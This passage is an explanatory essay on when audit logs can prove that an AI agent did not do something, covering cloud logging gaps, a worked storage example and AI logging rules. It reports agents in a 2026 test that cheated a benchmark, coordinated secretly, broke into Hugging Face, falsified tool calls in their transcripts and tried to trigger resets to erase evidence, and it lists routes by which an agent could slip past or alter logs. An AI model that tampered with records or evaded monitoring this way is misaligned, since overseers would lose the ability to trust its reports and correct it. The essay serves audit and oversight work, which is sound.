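Sometimes a better log can record what an auditor would otherwise have to infer from a missing entry. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that its measure of how much of a run the log covers cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and suggests that logs might need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Similarly, Wu and colleagues accept a recorded refusal as evidence that a request went no further, but they do not let an auditor infer a refusal just because the next step has no entry.

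### Whether anyone can prove a negative

The UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)*, a post for criminal lawyers in North Carolina, says that lawyers prove negatives all the time, despite the common objection that nobody can. For instance, a prosecutor can use a missing sales receipt to show that an employee did not ring up an item before taking it from the shop. Rule 803 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen if an organisation regularly kept a record of such matters and nothing suggests that the record is untrustworthy. The rule covers only whether a court may hear the evidence, and the jury still has to weigh it.

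An American appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, faced the problem of a missing entry in an early computer log in *United States v. De Georgia* (1969). Richard De Georgia had confessed to stealing a Mustang from the rental company Hertz but later withdrew the confession, so the prosecution needed other evidence that the car was stolen. Hertz's computer showed that a customer had returned it on 30 June 1968, and a security manager who checked on 26 July found no later rental. De Georgia said he had borrowed the car from a friend who had leased it. That could have been true if an employee had rented out the car without recording it.

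The court accepted the missing entry as evidence. It reasoned that if a company relies on a record designed to contain every rental, and that record shows none between two dates, then "no such transaction occurred between those dates". The alternative was to have every employee who might have rented out the car testify from memory. Judge Ely agreed with the result but wanted stricter proof that the accuracy of such records was "not merely probable, but highly probable".

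The court could reach a conclusion because the claim covered only one car, one company, one kind of transaction and less than four weeks. The publisher's claim is similarly narrow, covering one account, one operation and one hour. The claim that "the agent never deletes anything" is much harder to prove, because it has no end date and no single log covers every system the agent could use.

"This log is complete" is itself a negative claim, because it means that no deletion bypassed the log. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that proving no action bypassed every recorded path remains out of reach. But there can be good positive evidence about how a log works. If a storage service can remove a file only through one piece of code, and that code always writes an entry first, an engineer can inspect the code and test it with deliberate deletions. A negative finding is then as strong as the evidence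 that the log would have recorded the action, which is also true of the Hertz computer and of most things that courts treat as proved.

The UNC post also gives an example of a record that cannot support a negative finding. Its author searched for North Carolina criminal appeals that cited either of the state's rules on missing records and found none, despite remembering having used both. Appeal decisions cover only the disputes that reach an appeal court, so a rule can be used at trials without appearing in them.

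## What a provider's log must cover to support a negative finding

The publisher's best evidence that its agent deleted nothing is the storage provider's log, but an empty search is worth only as much as the log's coverage. Six conditions have to hold before the publisher can rely on one:

- Every route by which the agent could have deleted a file passes a point where the provider writes an entry.
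- The provider was recording that type of event throughout the period.
- The entries include the arguments that decide the claim, such as the name of the file.
- The entries still exist.
- Any loss, delay or pause in recording would be visible.
- The search would have found the entry.

If one of these fails, the capture probability falls, sometimes to zero. Many failures come from ordinary settings that providers document publicly, so the publisher can check for them before it needs the log.

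### Routes that bypass the log

Suppose the publisher keeps its royalty statements in a bucket, a container for files in AWS's storage service, Amazon S3. CloudTrail separates management events, which are operations on the bucket itself, such as creating it or changing its rules, from data events, which are operations on the files inside, such as reading or deleting them. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, a customer has to add each type of resource explicitly to record its data events. Files in an ordinary bucket are one type, and access points, which are separate addresses for reaching a bucket, are another. A log set up for files may therefore not capture every request made through an access point.

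S3 can also delete files without a deletion request, under a lifecycle rule that removes them once they reach a certain age. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, S3's server access log records these removals but CloudTrail does not. An agent could therefore set a rule that removes everything older than a day, and CloudTrail would record only the rule change, as a management event. Someone searching only for deletions would miss it.

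Coverage also depends on who owns the bucket. The publisher's log can include requests from any account if the publisher owns the bucket, but includes only requests from the publisher's own account if a distributor owns it. In the second case, an agent that had obtained one of the distributor's keys could delete files without leaving an entry that the publisher can see.

Some ways of reading data never reach the provider, so its log can't record them. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, writes a record called MailItemsAccessed when someone opens or downloads messages, and Microsoft says this record covers every mail protocol. But once Outlook has downloaded a mailbox to a laptop, anyone using that laptop can read the messages offline without creating further records. An agent with access to the laptop's files could do the same.

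Other omissions matter only for certain claims. Companies can connect to S3 over a private network link that has its own access policy. If that policy blocks a request, AWS delivers no entry for it in either log. A blocked request can't delete anything, so the omission doesn't weaken the claim that the agent deleted nothing, though it would undermine the claim that the agent never tried to.

### Settings during the period

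CloudTrail records data events only if the customer enables them, at extra cost. With the default settings, an empty CloudTrail search therefore does not show that the agent deleted nothing.

A customer who records data events can still limit them by file name, operation, or caller identity, or to only reads or only writes. In one of AWS's examples, the customer records only writes to files whose names begin with "my-images". CloudTrail records the deletion of a picture under "my-images" but not the deletion of a file under "my-videos". It also does not record a download of the picture, because a download is a read. The log would still fill with entries every day, and a person who saw them could easily assume it covered the whole bucket.

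The publisher also needs to know what the logging settings were at the time, which the current settings don't show. CloudTrail's Event history, a searchable list of management events, can help because changes to the logging settings are management events, like the StartLogging call in AWS's sample entry. Customers can also set up trails, which save events to a bucket for longer. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes the history as immutable and unaffected by changes to trails, so someone who switches off a trail can't keep that change out of the history. Each AWS Region has its own history, so the publisher has to search the right one.

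Microsoft's coverage of mail access depends on the customer's licence. Microsoft now enables MailItemsAccessed, the record that shows mail being read, by default for users with E3 and E5 business licences. It previously reserved the record for customers with a premium audit licence, and planned to extend it to standard customers between late June and mid-September 2024. A standard customer who searched for reads in January 2024 and found none could not tell from that result whether anyone had read the mail.

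### Arguments that decide the claim

When someone deletes many files with a single request, CloudTrail normally writes one entry for the batch and one for each file, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. A customer can filter out the entries for individual files. The remaining entry would show that a batch was deleted, but the publisher might not be able to tell whether it included any royalty statements.

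The publisher may find it harder to confirm that nobody gave an outsider access to a statement. If a caller in another account grants access by email address, AWS gives the caller the full log entry, but the bucket owner's copy shows only that someone changed the permissions. It omits the address and the permission granted, so the owner can't distinguish a leak from a harmless change.

Mail records lose detail in a similar way. When the desktop version of Outlook downloads a folder, Microsoft writes one record for the folder instead of one for each message, to limit the volume of records. An investigator can't use that record to show that a particular message wasn't downloaded. Microsoft advises investigators to assume that the intruder has every message in the folder.

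### Entries that no longer exist

CloudTrail's Event history covers the past 90 days. A trail can keep entries for as long as the customer wants, but a lifecycle rule the customer sets on the storage bucket can delete old log files. If AWS can't deliver log files because the customer has misconfigured the bucket, it keeps trying for 30 days. If the fault lasts longer, some entries may never arrive.

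Before searching, the publisher should find the earliest surviving entry of each relevant type. If any of these entries is later than the start of the period, the search can't support a finding about the whole period.

### Losses, delays and throttling

CloudTrail typically delivers entries about five minutes after the operation, though AWS does not guarantee this. The server access log usually takes a few hours. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that some entries never arrive and that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". AWS also says that entries rarely go missing, so a search of this log that finds no deletion is good evidence that none happened, but not enough for a verdict of "supported".

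A reader must also be able to distinguish an hour with no activity from one whose logs are missing. AWS CloudTrail can deliver a signed digest file every hour, containing a hash of each log file from that hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, it does so even when there was no activity, so a missing digest suggests a problem. If someone stops and restarts the trail, the next digest contains no reference to the previous one, which marks the break. Customers can use these files to detect a deleted or altered log file, or to show that none arrived in a given period, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. The digests don't show whether the trail was set to record deletion events.

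Some providers stop recording when there is too much activity. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* said that if a mailbox generated more than 1,000 MailItemsAccessed records in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online stopped writing them for that mailbox for the next 24 hours. NVISO's guide for investigators, *What Did the Attacker Read?*, still described this throttling in October 2025. It advised checking for throttling first and, if there was any, assuming that the attacker might have read the whole mailbox. As of May 2026, Microsoft's guidance doesn't mention a limit, but it doesn't say the limit was removed either, so investigators should still check.

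Microsoft has said that throttling affects fewer than 1% of mailboxes, as Petri's *Interpreting the Office 365 MailItemsAccessed Audit Event* reports. That figure is a poor guide to agents, because an agent summarising ten years of correspondence is probably much more likely to reach the limit than an ordinary user. The records would then stop just when the agent was reading the most.

Exchange Online also records only the first access when the same user opens the same message twice within an hour, unless a detail such as the network address, mail program or session has changed. An agent working inside its user's own browser session could share all these details with the user. If the user opened a message at 10:00 and the agent opened it at 10:20, the log might contain no separate record of the agent's access.

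A provider can also lose logs through its own fault. In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs. A customer who searched the affected logs could have mistaken the missing entries for a lack of activity. Anyone relying on a Microsoft log from that month should check whether the customer was affected. If so, an empty search of the missing period can't settle whether the activity occurred.

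### Searches that miss the entry

Even a complete log can't support a negative finding if the investigator searches in the wrong place. The AWS support page *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event history?* explains that Event history never displays data events, even for customers who record them. Customers have to query the log files instead. An investigator who searched Event history for file deletions in S3 would find none, whatever the agent had done.

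A search can also miss an event because the log records the operation under a different name. AWS CloudTrail records PutBucketLifecycleConfiguration, the operation that changes a bucket's lifecycle rules, as PutBucketLifecycle, so an exact search for the first name finds nothing. A limit on the number of results can also hide records. The sample search in Microsoft's guidance asks for at most 1,000 records, which could leave out the relevant one in a busy mailbox.

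All these mistakes produce the same reassuring result, an empty list. The simplest protection is a positive control, in which someone performs an action of the relevant kind and checks that the same search finds it.

### The Copilot gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's files and answer questions about them. Microsoft's Purview audit log should record every file that Copilot reads for a user. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that some of these entries were missing. As he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he only had to ask Copilot to summarise a file without giving him a link to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the log did not show that it had read the file.

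Korman was trying to create audit entries to test a feature that Pistachio was developing when he saw that the log was unreliable. The attempt was in effect a failed positive control. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had reported the same problem to Microsoft a year earlier.

Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It also told him it had no plans to inform customers. An investigator who relied on Microsoft's notices would therefore have had no reason to doubt a Copilot log from the preceding months.

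This is Korman's own account, and he didn't measure how often ordinary requests left no entry, so his statement that any company using Copilot "probably" has a wrong log is a guess. The frequency hardly matters for deliberate concealment, because a person who wanted to read a file unnoticed could choose the wording that left no entry. No search of Copilot's entries from before the fix can rule out such a read.

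Someone who tested the log only by asking for an ordinary summary, with a link, would have missed the flaw because the expected entry would have appeared. A positive control needs to perform the action in different ways, particularly those that a person or agent with something to hide might choose.

An investigator who searched only for FileAccessed events would miss everything read through Copilot, even if Copilot's reads were logged correctly. The log contains a FileAccessed event when a user opens a file directly, but a CopilotInteraction record when Copilot reads the file for the user. Korman thinks separate records are the right design, because the user did not open the file.

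### A worked example: two weeks in one bucket

Suppose the publisher wants to know whether its agent read or deleted any of the forty statements in its S3 bucket between 1 and 14 September 2026. The publisher owns the bucket, and the agent has its own key. The settings and entries in this example are invented.

Here, "read" means obtaining a file's contents, by downloading the file or copying it elsewhere. Seeing its name in a list doesn't count. "Deleted" includes overwriting, because replacing a statement with an empty file also destroys it.

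The publisher then lists the routes by which the agent could have done either, and finds the record that would show each one.

| Route | Where it would appear | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a file | CloudTrail data events | The trail recorded reads for the whole bucket |
| Copying a file elsewhere | CloudTrail data events | Which entries a test copy produces |
| Deleting or overwriting files, singly or in a batch | CloudTrail data events | The trail recorded writes and did not filter out any operation |
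| Using an access point | CloudTrail data events for access points | Whether the bucket has any access points |
| Setting a lifecycle rule | CloudTrail management events, with the removals in the server access log | Rules in force during the period, and changes to them |
| Starting another program that reads or deletes the files | CloudTrail data events, under that program's identity | The trail did not filter out any identity or AWS service |

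Because of the last route, the publisher has to search for every operation on the bucket, whoever performed it. If it searched only for the agent's key, it would miss operations by a program that the agent had started under another identity.

Since July, the trail has recorded reads and writes for the whole bucket, with no filters, except for 26 hours in September when CloudTrail recorded no reads. The bucket has no access points. Event history shows that at 16:00 on 9 September an engineer limited the trail to writes to save money, and that a colleague restored reads at 18:00 the next day. All 336 hourly digests for the two weeks are present and correctly linked, but they don't show the gap because the trail never stopped.

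The publisher then runs its positive controls. An engineer uses the agent's key to download, copy, overwrite and delete several test files, some of them in a batch, and waits for the entries to arrive. The saved search finds all the operations. This shows that the log and the search work today, but not that they worked in early September.

Actions known to have happened during the period are better controls. The publisher's backup script downloads all forty statements every night at 02:00. The search finds all forty downloads on thirteen of the fourteen nights and none on 10 September, the night that fell within the gap. The missing downloads would have revealed a problem even if nobody had checked Event history.

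Outside the gap, CloudTrail captured all 520 expected downloads. By the rule of three, the log misses at most about 0.6% of such reads, if it misses them independently. The publisher should not assume independence, because a fault could easily remove a whole night's entries at once. If each of the thirteen nights counts as one test, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 21%.

The object versions provide a check that doesn't depend on the log. The publisher had turned on versioning, so S3 keeps the old version when someone overwrites or deletes a file. An ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the file, although a user with enough permission can remove a version permanently. All forty statements still have the version identifiers listed on 31 August, and none has a deletion marker. This rules out a lasting deletion, as well as a deletion followed by a new upload, which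 would have a new identifier. The agent could still have hidden a file and then removed the marker, leaving the original version in place. To rule that out, the publisher depends on CloudTrail, which would have recorded both steps. The versions also can't show whether the agent read a file.

The search found no deletions or overwritten files in the two weeks. There was no lifecycle rule, and nobody tried to add one. The only reads were by the backup script and two editors, who confirm that they opened those statements themselves.

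For the 26-hour gap, the publisher checks the server access log, which contains the forty backup downloads from 10 September and no other reads. That makes a read by the agent during the gap much less likely, but the claim about reads is still undecidable for those hours because AWS does not guarantee that the log is complete.

The finding could then read as follows:

"The agent did not delete or overwrite any of the forty statements between 1 and 14 September 2026. CloudTrail was recording all writes to the bucket and shows no deletion or overwrite of them, the bucket had no lifecycle rule, and every file still has its original version. We could not tell whether the agent read any of the statements. CloudTrail shows no read by the agent, but it did not record reads between 16:00 on 9 September and 18:00 on 10 September (UTC). The server access log shows none in those hours but may be incomplete.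 We did not examine copies of the statements kept outside the bucket."

The part about deletions relies on AWS having recorded what passed through its service. Zhao and colleagues assume that independent log writers do this. The controls and versions make that assumption more credible here, but the publisher can't prove it from outside AWS.

### What laws and standards guarantee

The engineer in this example was free to switch off the recording of reads, but operators of some AI systems will soon be legally required to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets the logging requirement for high-risk systems. As amended in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

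Two other articles, which take effect on the same dates, cover retention. Article 19 requires the company that supplies the AI system to keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. The publisher's agent probably isn't a high-risk system, since it only sends royalty statements. Even if it were, these articles would not require the publisher to record data events in its storage account, because Article 12 concerns the AI system's own logging.

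Technical standards could fill in the details, but they are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was still under approval in late September. Zhao and colleagues didn't have access to the texts, so their criticism of current guidance doesn't cover either standard.

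The public IETF draft now called AIMS, which is voluntary to implement, sets seven minimum fields for agents' audit events. It also requires audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. But the minimum fields leave out arguments such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and still not be enough to show that the agent never emailed a competitor.

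Sharif (2026) proposed another format to the IETF in *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual draft that was due to expire on 29 September 2026. To protect privacy, it requires a hash of each tool call's arguments rather than the arguments themselves. An investigator who knows the exact arguments of a suspected call can hash them and look for a match in the log. But to show that the agent sent nothing to a certain address, the investigator would have to guess every possible subject line, message and attachment, because changing any of them changes the hash. The draft does help with negative findings by requiring an agent that resumes after a crash to record any gap the crash left in the log.

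Meeting all the published requirements would not be enough for a log to confirm that an agent deleted nothing, because none of them requires an independent record of every action. Zhao and colleagues therefore want guidance to recommend that each deployment name a second system, such as a gateway, to record each class of consequential action, and that the two records be compared routinely. They also advise buyers of agent systems to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. For a storage bucket, buyers should also ask whether the log includes data events, which AWS does not log by default.

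## Logs that the agent can influence

The publisher's finding about its storage account was based on CloudTrail, which AWS writes on its own systems. Other records of an agent's work are easier for the agent to access. The harness record is often stored on the machine where the agent runs commands, and an agent whose key has enough permissions can change a provider's logging settings or delete the log files a customer has stored. An investigator needs to know what the agent could have done to a log before relying on it.

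### Six kinds of influence

The table shows how each kind of influence affects whether a reader can infer from an entry that the recorded action happened, and from a missing entry that nothing happened.

| What the agent can do | What an entry shows | What a missing entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Write the entry itself | What the agent claims | Nothing, since the agent may have left the action out |
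| Edit or delete stored entries | The action, if the agent can only delete; little, if it can also edit or add | Nothing, for any entry within its reach |
| Affect what the recorder observes | What reached the recorder, which may not be what happened | Little, since the real action may appear as a different one |
| Cause gaps | The action | Nothing about the gap, or about the whole period if a gap would be invisible |
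| Act through unlogged channels or other identities | The action, perhaps under the wrong name | Nothing about those channels and identities |
| Gain administrator rights over the logging system | Little, for any entry still stored there | Nothing |

Even an entry that the agent wrote can be useful. If the publisher's agent records in its work diary that it deleted the wrong statement, the publisher should take the entry seriously, because an agent has little reason to invent such a mistake. However, a diary that mentions no deletions is no better evidence that none happened than the agent's closing message.

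An agent that can delete log entries makes the log less unreliable than one that can edit them. Suppose the agent's key can delete files from the bucket where the publisher's trail stores its logs, but can't write to that bucket. Every surviving entry came from AWS, so an entry for a deletion would still contradict the agent's report. A search that found no such entry would prove nothing unless the publisher could show that no log file was missing.

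A recorder may work perfectly and still produce a false record if the agent affects what it observes. If the "tidy" script had printed "12 files checked" after removing its twelve files, the harness record would contain that false line, and protecting the record afterwards would not correct it.

Gaps in a log are most harmful when the agent can choose when they occur. Even if a log loses few entries on average, an agent that can interrupt it for one minute can delete a file during that minute, and the log will not record the deletion.

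### The agents that wanted to change their transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified vulnerability offers no way in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software.

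Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

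Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Many held back from submitting it because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts (the harness records) and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but their belief that it did gave hundreds of capable agents a reason to alter the records of their own work. This makes the incident an unusually demanding test of those records.

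The researchers spent six days on site over three visits. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

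During the attack, agents also used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed on the internet, and they routed requests through a cloud machine belonging to a customer of another company. Someone who searched Hugging Face's logs for OpenAI's accounts or addresses could therefore have missed much of the attack.

### Entries for events that did not happen

Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In these calls, the command or output in the transcript did not match what had really run. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the command returns immediately and prints "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small tests like this one and were easy to spot.

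At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. An earlier, looser count of around 50% included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. When agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but an investigator would be reading the same falsified transcript. These agents had a strong motive, days of running time and a place to share methods, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often an ordinary office agent would try this.

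The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the AI classifier that produced it missed several cases that the researchers found, including one by the agent that started the message board. More extensive falsification would also have been harder to detect. The researchers think it unlikely, because they would expect to have seen some attempts that went beyond the crude tests but were still detectable. This argument is reasonable, since the agents openly shared their methods on the board. But the researchers did not search the board thoroughly for reports of greater success, so they could not rule out more extensive falsification.

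The method had two weaknesses that help an investigator. An agent had to prepare for the falsification with steps that appeared in its transcript, so anyone who recognises those steps knows where to stop trusting the transcript. The agent also could not see any output missing from the transcript. This would hinder an agent that wanted to read a file secretly, but would matter less to one that wanted to delete a file, because the deletion works even if the agent never sees the result.

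Zhao and colleagues' model assumes that the audited party never invents an action, and the falsified calls violate that assumption. They are harder to spot than the invented refunds because, in July, they appeared in the harness record in the same format as the genuine tool calls around them. The invented refunds appeared in closing messages, which readers know are only claims.

If an agent could have falsified its harness record, an auditor needs the provider's entry before returning "contradicted". The harness record is still a good guide to which entry to look for.

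Agents also edited and deleted log files on the machines they were running on. This didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI collected those by a different mechanism. The agents' reasoning shows that they usually understood this, and some altered the local files anyway in case it helped. An investigator who relied on the local files would have read versions the agents had edited.

### Tracing messages back to transcripts

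The researchers used the message board to estimate how much of the agents' activity the transcripts contained. They randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that posted each message.

It found the exact action for 93 of the messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably posted the message but could not find the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or that part of the activity had been lost. It could not trace the remaining message to any agent.

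From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. An investigator can thus have a transcript for almost every agent and still lack some of what those agents did. With a sample of 100, the results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with true shares as low as about 95% for activity by these agents and 87% for activity in the transcripts.

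An earlier version of the test had shown that many transcripts were missing. For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 such messages, traced 25% of them and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simple rule that selected any ExploitGym run from that week in which the board's address appeared. The researchers did not discover until that visit that agents had falsified tool calls.

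The test samples only messages that were still on the board, so it excludes any that an agent might have deleted. It also measures only how well the transcripts captured the posting of messages. An agent's other actions might have been missing from the transcripts more or less often.

Agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board did not cover, including other parts of Artifactory, an external service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within Artifactory. The researchers' own searches suggested that the other places held a small minority of the total, but they did not investigate either estimate closely.

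### Activity lost in resets

Resets caused much of the missing activity. An agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, sometimes returned to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent activity from both its transcript and its memory. Messages it had posted remained on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had lost activity in a reset, and it mentioned in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Using a separate method, the researchers estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

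Some agents tried to trigger resets on purpose, and at least one considered doing so to remove evidence of cheating from its transcript. An early volunteer stopped responding right after its attempt, and its transcript ends there. The researchers saw no attempt succeed, but a successful one would have erased the steps that led to it. Their confidence that none succeeded comes mainly from agents' reports of a long series of failures on the message board, which resets did not erase.

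The 90% figure may not apply equally to every kind of action, because the resets may not have removed activity at random. Wijk and colleagues saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' experiments with falsifying tool calls had set off some of the resets. If so, the transcripts are most likely to be missing activity from the moments when agents were tampering with them, and the chance that they captured any given act of tampering is below 90%.

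### Searches by unreliable analysts

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so three people could not read them in six days. The researchers gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deleting messages or deceiving people, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

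The AI analysis contained serious errors. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one summarised a case in which an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

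GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

Such errors do more harm to negative findings than to positive ones. If an analyst reports a falsified tool call, a person can check that point in the transcript. A finding that no agent successfully edited an old entry has no such passage to check, so it depends on the analyst having noticed everything relevant.

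The earlier formula for an empty search holds only if the search finds every relevant entry in the log. If the analyst can miss entries, the capture probability has to be multiplied by the chance that the analyst notices an entry. For example, if transcripts capture 90% of a certain kind of action and an AI analyst notices 80% of those captured, the search will find only 72% of these actions. If the prior probability of an action was 10%, an empty search lowers it to 3%, compared with 1.1% for an analyst that misses nothing. An investigator can estimate how often the analyst notices an entry by planting known examples in the transcripts and counting how many it reports.

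### The dispute over access

Before the investigation began, METR listed what independent researchers would need after an incident like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list included the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. OpenAI granted the interviews and eventually most of the relevant transcripts. It said the main model was off limits even to its own researchers. The agreed scope excluded the causes of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach.

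The Indian Express criticised the arrangement because OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the scope to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers in its offices for only a few days. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. In November 2026, after OpenAI announced a new round of outside assessments, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* objected that the assessors would again have limited access and that OpenAI could often choose which employees they spoke to. It cited METR's own view that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee.

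Wijk and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism in the METR and Redwood report. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also say that OpenAI answered their questions openly, invited them back twice and supplied more data when asked.

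Both sides have a point. The 96 falsified transcripts are good evidence of tampering regardless of who chose the transcripts. The restrictions do more to weaken the finding that no agent successfully rewrote its past entries, because that finding covers only the runs and dates that OpenAI supplied. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the researchers would have had no more than about 285 transcripts and would not have known about the falsified tool calls.

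### Dating trust in a log

The researchers also looked for signs that agents had deleted or edited messages on the board. They found attempts in the transcripts but no successes, and they thought the agents had little need to delete messages. They concluded that tampering had probably not materially altered their copy, but they could not rule it out because of what happened between the end of the investigation period and when OpenAI made the copy.

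| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on the board as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | According to OpenAI, a model gains administrator access to Artifactory for the first time | Agents may be able to alter anything stored there |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of Artifactory | Earlier messages are lost, but the new store starts clean |
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board | The record begins |
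| By 13 July | Agents have administrator credentials for the new Artifactory | Agents may again be able to alter stored messages |
| By 19 July | Agents have administrator rights on a cluster of machines that runs Artifactory | Editing and deletion become relatively feasible |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the board | Later changes can't affect the copy |

The researchers had no transcripts from after 13 July. If an agent deleted a message on 19 July, the message would be missing from the copy, and the transcript showing the deletion would be missing from the dataset. Searching both records would not reveal the deletion. The same break-in may also have given agents new ways to alter stored transcripts, so the finding that no agent altered them applies only up to 13 July.

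An administrator can change old entries as well as new ones, so discarding the messages dated after 13 July would not solve the problem. A message from 9 July that was still in Artifactory on 19 July was exposed to whatever the agents could do that day. If OpenAI had copied the board to a separate system on 12 July, that copy would have been safe from everything the agents did later. Investigators should therefore trust only log entries that were stored or copied out of the agent's reach before it could alter them.

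The boundary belongs at the earliest time the agent could have gained access, because the time when someone noticed is usually too late. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the attack. The claim that an agent had no access before a certain date is also a negative finding and needs its own evidence. OpenAI gave 26 June as the first time a model gained administrator access to Artifactory, but checking that date was outside the researchers' scope.

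An investigator also needs accurate times to tell whether an action came before or after a break-in. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a website's reply. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, enough to place an action before a break-in when it came after.

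In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026), METR argues that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. For logs, this would mean at least storing copies where no agent's credentials work and recording every change to who can administer the system.

Suppose the publisher's agent gained administrator rights over the publisher's AWS account at 14:00 on 12 September. The publisher copies its CloudTrail files at 02:00 every night to a separate account that the agent's key cannot open. The entries in that morning's copy are as trustworthy as before. AWS wrote the entries for the next twelve hours before the agent gained these rights, but the only stored files were within the agent's reach from 14:00, so it could have deleted them. Cryptographic protection may show whether it did. From 14:00 the agent could also have switched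 off the recording of file deletions, in which case later deletions would have left no entries to recover. CloudTrail's Event history would still show the change of settings, but not what the agent deleted afterwards.

If the search finds no deletions, the publisher can report that the agent deleted nothing up to the last entry in the 02:00 copy. To report the same for the twelve hours before the agent gained its new rights at 14:00, the publisher first has to show that no log file is missing or altered. For the time after 14:00, the publisher needs other evidence, such as a file list that was made before then and stored where the agent could not change it.

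## What hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees prove about a log

The publisher can rely on CloudTrail for the twelve hours before its agent gained administrator rights only if it can show that nobody altered or removed a log file. Whoever keeps a log can make this possible by sealing it, which means storing extra values that reveal later changes. The usual methods all rely on a hash function. Anyone can compute the hash of a text, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

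### A chain of four entries

A hash chain links each log entry to all the entries before it. If eᵢ is the text of entry i, the logging program computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two texts end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the publisher's log has four entries:

| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, email the first author | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
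| 2 | 09:21, delete statement 17 | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
| 3 | 09:30, email the second author | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |
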